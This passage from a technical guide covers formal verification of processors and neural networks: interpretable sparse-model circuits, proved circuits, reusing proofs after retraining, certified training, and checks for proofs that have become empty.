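| Opening mark | "Is this a quotation mark?" | "Which kind?" |
|---|---|---|
| Double | positive | positive |
| Single | positive | negative |

The first layer computes both values. A much later attention layer uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. These values are good candidates for an internal interface because each has a short description that does not depend on the rest of the circuit. One could state a lemma about the first layer and another about the attention layer.

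Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted, correctly, that the model would fail on long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. A correct lemma about this circuit would need a limit on the length of the list.

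Gao and colleagues showed by experiment, not by proving such lemmas, that a network can still do a task with only that task's circuit and fails without it. They acknowledge that freezing the other parts at their averages is an imperfect test. They explained three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and the later two were less tidy than the one for strings. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one by one, far more than in ordinary models.

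The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. Gao and colleagues have also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with linear maps that translate between the two at each layer. Changing the "which kind?" value in one sparse model and translating the change made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. If such translations became accurate enough, a sparse model could serve as a replacement network for an entire small model.

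### Circuits with a proof

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) add the missing proof for small image networks. They require a circuit's output to stay within δ of the whole network's output for every input in a region. To check this, they place a copy of the circuit beside the network, give both the same input and pass the pair to the verifier α,β-CROWN.

The basic search starts with the whole network and goes through its components one at a time, removing each one if the verifier can prove that the circuit still matches the network without it. The usual method checks for a match only on sample inputs. The table compares the two methods, and the "holds" columns give the share of circuits that match the network over the whole region.

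| Images | Sampling: holds | Proof: holds | Sampling: size | Proof: size | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Taxiways (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second in each case, but most of the circuits it produced failed to match the network on some inputs close to the tested images. Adding at most three or four components was enough to prove that they matched. This is strong evidence that testing a circuit only on examples is not enough to justify trusting it.

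The method also requires choosing values for the parts outside the circuit. Setting them to zero or to an average may create a combination of values that never occurs in the real network. Hadad and colleagues can instead prove that the circuit matches for every combination of values those parts could take on inputs in the region.

A proved circuit may not be the only explanation. One of their examples combines several components with exclusive or, under which two equal values cancel. The inputs are p and q, and the network outputs q. A circuit with the components q, p and p is correct. Removing any one of the three breaks it, but removing both copies of p leaves a correct circuit with one component. Another correct circuit combines p with "p exclusive or q". A search that removes one component at a time may therefore stop at a circuit larger than necessary, and two searches may find different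 faithful circuits.

This is less of a problem for dividing a proof than for understanding a network. Any circuit within δ of the network can replace it, provided the property holds with enough margin. But the proofs still depend on ordinary network verifiers, so they have the same limits on size.

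## Keeping proofs valid through redesign and retraining

A proof about a circuit or a network applies to one version of it. Processor designers keep changing their RTL until manufacture, and developers retrain networks as they collect new data. After each change, someone has to find out which lemmas still hold. How much work that takes depends largely on how the proof is split into lemmas.

### Rerunning the processor proofs

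In 2011 the design of Centaur's Nano processor was about 600,000 lines of Verilog, the predecessor of SystemVerilog. Slobodová and colleagues could translate all of it into an ACL2 model in about 20 minutes, fast enough to rerun a large part of their proofs every night. By 2021 the proofs were part of Centaur's continuous integration, in which servers reran them whenever someone changed the circuits, the microcode, the microarchitecture or the proof tools.

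Centaur at first proved isolated facts about a design. Slobodova and colleagues explain that the team later began its proofs early in a project, while parts of the design were still missing, so each proof had to stay valid for months or years. Several habits made it practical to maintain proofs for that long.

The framework rebuilds its model of the execution hardware from the RTL after every change, so nobody can mistakenly prove a theorem about an outdated copy. The team also states its execution lemmas about the whole execution module instead of the adder or multiplier inside it. Goel and colleagues report that the module's interface changes much less often than the interfaces of its parts. For example, if designers move a register from the adder into the surrounding logic, a lemma about the adder alone may need rewriting, but a lemma about the module can stay the same.

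Few of the proofs need invariants, which also helps. An invariant describes how the hardware uses its internal registers, so a redesign can break it even when every result is still correct.

The framework generates the decoding lemmas from the instruction table, inst.lst. When an engineer adds an instruction to the table, work on its decoding proof can begin before anyone has specified what the instruction computes.

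The proofs usually need no repair after everyday changes, such as moving a routine to a new ROM address or having uops use different internal registers. They also remain valid when the microcode ROM's storage format changes, because the simulator runs the RTL that reads the ROM. Engineers have to repair the proofs when a uop's meaning changes, or when a redesign breaks a hand-made argument about a multiplier's internal signals or a divider's invariant.

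A run can fail for reasons other than a bug. An execution lemma may fail because someone deliberately changed the design or a uop specification, and a microcode lemma may fail because new microcode needs a different proof.

### What retraining changes

A software or hardware edit usually affects a small part of a large design, but training a neural network on a few new examples can alter every weight, even if the specification stays the same. This is because training calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weights together.

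The network with two ReLUs that cancel shows what this does to a proof. Its output was ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x)/2, and the claim was that this stays between −0.1 and 0.1 for x from −1 to 1. Suppose retraining produces

f(x) = ReLU(1.02x) − 0.49 × ReLU(2.01x).

For x ≤ 0 the output is still 0. For x ≥ 0 it is 0.0351x, which is at most about 0.035. The claim is still true and the same two cases prove it, but the old calculation gave exactly 0, which is wrong for the new weights. If retraining had changed the 0.49 to 0.4, f(1) would be 0.216 and the claim would be false. Either way, someone has to check the same claim again after retraining.

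A network's accuracy gives little indication of whether its robustness can still be proved after retraining. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. They then gave the verifier α,β-CROWN five minutes to prove robustness around each of 100 test images. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a radius of 0.007, the verifier succeeded on 54.3 percent of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For networks that detected frost in photographs of Mars, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for the verifier's success rate.

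Some of that spread may come from networks that are robust but hard to verify, since a timeout counts as a failure. Fine-tuning may also change a network less than retraining it from a new seed. Even so, two networks with almost the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much we can prove about them.

### Reusing the old proof

Branch and bound produces a tree of cases, and a slightly altered network often needs nearly the same tree. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that starts from the original network's tree. In the paper's small example, the verifier computes bounds nine times for the original network. It fails on four problems, splits each in two and succeeds on the five cases that remain. For the altered network, IVAN can start with those five cases. It also drops splits that hardly improved the bounds, which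 reduces the five cases to three.

IVAN recomputes every bound from the new weights, so an unsuitable tree can waste time but can't produce a false proof. The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than starting the proof from scratch. The first two columns of results are for networks whose weights the team rounded to 16 or 8 bits, and the others are for networks with random changes to every weight.

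| Network | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| Digits, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wider | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deeper | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

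Reusing the tree helped most on hard problems, cutting the time for one from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. But after a random change of 10 percent, it was slower than starting again for four of the five networks. The comparison was with older verifiers running on CPUs, so the gain over a GPU tool such as α,β-CROWN could be different.

For changes to the last layer alone, Ugare and colleagues prove how much the old tree can absorb. Let m be the margin by which the old proof succeeded, s the largest possible size of the last layer's input, and c the size of the coefficients in the property. The same tree still works if

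size of the weight change ≤ m / (c × s),

where each size is the square root of a sum of squares. With m = 2, c = 1 and s = 40, the weights may move by 0.05 in total. A proof with a comfortable margin is therefore easier to maintain.

IVAN speeds up proofs of properties that still hold after a network is changed. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does about as well as IVAN on those properties and clearly better when the changed network violates the property.

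A verifier can also reuse results from the middle of a network. In *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) store "templates". A template gives a range for each unit in one layer, and the remaining layers are sure to give the right answer for any values within those ranges. Suppose a unit computes 5x₁ + 5x₂, with x₁ between 0 and 0.1 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.4. Its value lies between 1.5 and 2.5. If an approximation changes the first weight to 4, the range becomes 1.5 to 2.4, which still fits within the original range. If the other units' values also stay within the template, the verifier can stop at that layer.

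The later layers have also changed, so the tool first adjusts each template and confirms that it works on the new network. The median speedup was 1.55 for networks with rounded weights and 1.48 for networks with 10 to 90 percent of their weights removed.

Templates don't always pay for themselves. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the time relative to ordinary verification:

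1 + overhead − ρ × (L − k)/L,

where L is the number of layers, k is the template's layer and ρ is the share of queries that fit a template. With seven layers, a template after the third and an overhead of 0.1, verification is 1.7 times as fast if 90 percent of queries fit. If only 10 percent fit, it is about 4 percent slower.

The share that fit depends on which ReLUs the queries leave undecided. A template must leave undecided every ReLU that is undecided in any query it covers, so if the queries differ too much, the template becomes too loose for the verifier to prove anything from it. Das and colleagues studied many queries about the same network, but a template for a retrained network must meet the same condition. Their tool tries a few queries first and avoids templates where they are unlikely to help. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method.

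Some stored results are safe to reuse only while the weights stay fixed. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) records combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that cannot occur, then uses them to speed up narrower queries about the same network by up to 1.9 times. After retraining, one of those combinations may become possible, so continuing to rule it out could lead to a false proof. An old list of splits is still safe to reuse because it only suggests where to look. Gross and colleagues avoided the problem in their proofs about 151 small networks by using an argument that holds for any weights and recomputing only the numbers.

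### Proving a range of updates in advance

Another approach is to prove the property for a whole region of weights before retraining, then keep every update inside that region. For example, suppose the one-unit network max(0, wx + c) has w = 2 and c = 1, and its output must be at most 3.5 for x from 0 to 1. The requirement holds for every w between 1.8 and 2.2 and every c between 0.8 and 1.2, because the output is then at most 3.4. If a retraining step would set w = 2.5 and c = 1.1, the output could reach 3.6. Moving w back to 2.2 limits the output to 3.3 and requires no new proof, because the weights are inside the proven region.

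In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) compute such regions by passing intervals for the weights through the network. They enlarge the region while accuracy on an earlier task stays above a chosen limit. Because they measure accuracy on a sample, they subtract an allowance for sampling error. With 5,000 examples and 99 percent confidence, their formula gives an allowance of about 2.1 percentage points.

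The guarantee covers only the old task. A region that contains only the original weights is also valid, but it allows no learning. Interval bounds also become looser with depth, which can leave a deep network's early layers with almost no room to change. In a test on photographs, the team updated only the last layer of an 18-layer network.

### Training for provability

Developers can also train a network so that a verifier is more likely to succeed. Certified training does this by including the verifier's worst case in the error that training reduces. For each training image, it bounds the scores over a neighbourhood of that image. The worst case combines the lowest possible score for the right label with the highest possible scores for the wrong ones.

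Suppose a network gives the right label a score of 5 and the highest-scoring wrong label a score of 2. Over the neighbourhood, the bounds guarantee only that the right label scores at least 1 and the wrong label at most 4. The worst-case margin is therefore −3, so training penalises the network even though its answer is right and there may be no adversarial example. Training can reduce the penalty by making the network less sensitive to its input or by keeping the inputs to its ReLUs away from zero, which tightens the bounds. Either change makes the later proof easier.

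Training for tight bounds reduces accuracy, because it moves away from some accurate networks whose bounds are loose. Das and colleagues describe SABR, a method that reduces this loss by computing bounds on small, carefully chosen parts of each neighbourhood.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines several accuracies that papers on the subject report. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network gets right. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves robustness, and attack accuracy is the share on which a particular attack fails. The true share of robust answers lies between certified and attack accuracy.

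Recent results show that certifiable networks still sacrifice considerable accuracy. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), the best network for small photographs (CIFAR-10) has a standard accuracy of 85.4 percent, compared with well over 90 percent for ordinary networks. Its certified accuracy is 44.3 percent at a radius of 0.75 and at most 12.5 percent at a radius of 2. On the much larger ImageNet collection, standard accuracy is 72.3 percent and certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 is 32.7 percent. The method uses random noise instead of interval bounds and measures distance differently, so these radii are not comparable with the pixel changes in verification competitions.

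Methods that use bounds are improving gradually. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), a network learns partly by imitating one that resists attacks but is hard to verify. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255, this raised standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.76 points and certified accuracy by 0.92 points over earlier methods. At 8/255, methods based on Lipschitz constants have done better.

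Gains this small are hard to interpret. Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers whose largest improvements ranged from 2 to 10 points, and none gave a confidence interval. Le and Cao used ordinary training, so certified training may vary less between seeds, but a single run is weak evidence either way. Differences in code can also matter, so *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) retrained earlier methods in a common codebase, using their best published settings.

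### Turning a specification into a penalty

Certified training usually aims at local robustness. A developer with a different property can turn its formula into a penalty. For the car in a crosswind, the controller had to satisfy |f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25, and a simple penalty is

max(0, |f(x, y) + 2x − y| − 1.25).

If the new reading is 1.5, the old reading is 1, and the network outputs −3.5, then the absolute value is 1.5 and the penalty is 0.25. Vehicle generates such penalties automatically.

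Bukhari and colleagues did this for the network that steers a robot along a Lego road. They translated logic into arithmetic on degrees of truth between 0 and 1. For example, "A and B" becomes the smaller of the two values, so training works on whichever part is less true. At each step, an attack searched images close to a given one for the worst violation, and training reduced the ordinary error and the penalty for that violation together.

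The network trained with the penalty satisfied the constraint far more often on the inputs tested, but it was no easier to verify. For the smaller of the two pixel changes tested, the proved ranges were slightly wider than without the penalty. Unlike certified training, the penalty acted only on violations that the attack found and did nothing to tighten the verifier's bounds. The network also contained operations that two of the verifiers could not process, so it is worth choosing the verifier before designing the network.

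### What to do after a change

First, establish exactly what changed. Compare the network file, the specification, the number format and the tool versions with those in the record of the last proof. Vehicle checks the network file by means of a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Then choose what to rerun:

| What changed | Rerun | Can keep |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit in an execution unit | Execution lemmas for its uops | Microcode lemmas, which use only the uop specifications |
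| The translator or microcode | Microcode lemmas for the instructions affected | Execution lemmas |
| A uop specification | Its execution lemma and every instruction proof that uses it | Decoding lemmas |
| A network's weights | The network property, and any bound on a replacement network | A system proof that holds for every network with the property |
| The model of the surroundings | The system proof, and the network property if it has to change | The network property if it stays the same |
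| The compiler or the chip's arithmetic | The proof linking code to equations, and the rounding allowance | The proof about the network in real arithmetic |

If full reruns take little compute, as Centaur's did, engineers should run everything and use the table to interpret failures. For a network, they should search for a counterexample before attempting a proof. They should reuse the old tree of cases after a small change such as rounding, and start a new tree after a large change. Timeouts should be recorded separately from counterexamples.

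A proof that passes after the change may still have become empty. Look for these signs:

- **No realistic input satisfies the precondition.** Ask the solver for one input that does, and count how many recorded inputs do before and after the change. An activation pattern that most images of a 1 used to follow may match hardly any after retraining.
- **The claim has shrunk.** The radius may be smaller, the list of excluded cases longer, or the number of generated lemmas lower than last time.
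- **A deliberately broken version also passes.** Swap two operands in a circuit, or replace the network with one that always gives the same answer. If the proof still succeeds, the property does not rule out that fault.
- **Performance has collapsed while the proof holds.** After retraining, also measure how well the network does its job, such as whether a dosing network still gives effective doses.
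- **Someone changed the specification to match the implementation.** Centaur's instruction proofs should expose such a change to a uop specification. A network property often has no second proof to do this, so someone who did not train the network should approve any edit to it.
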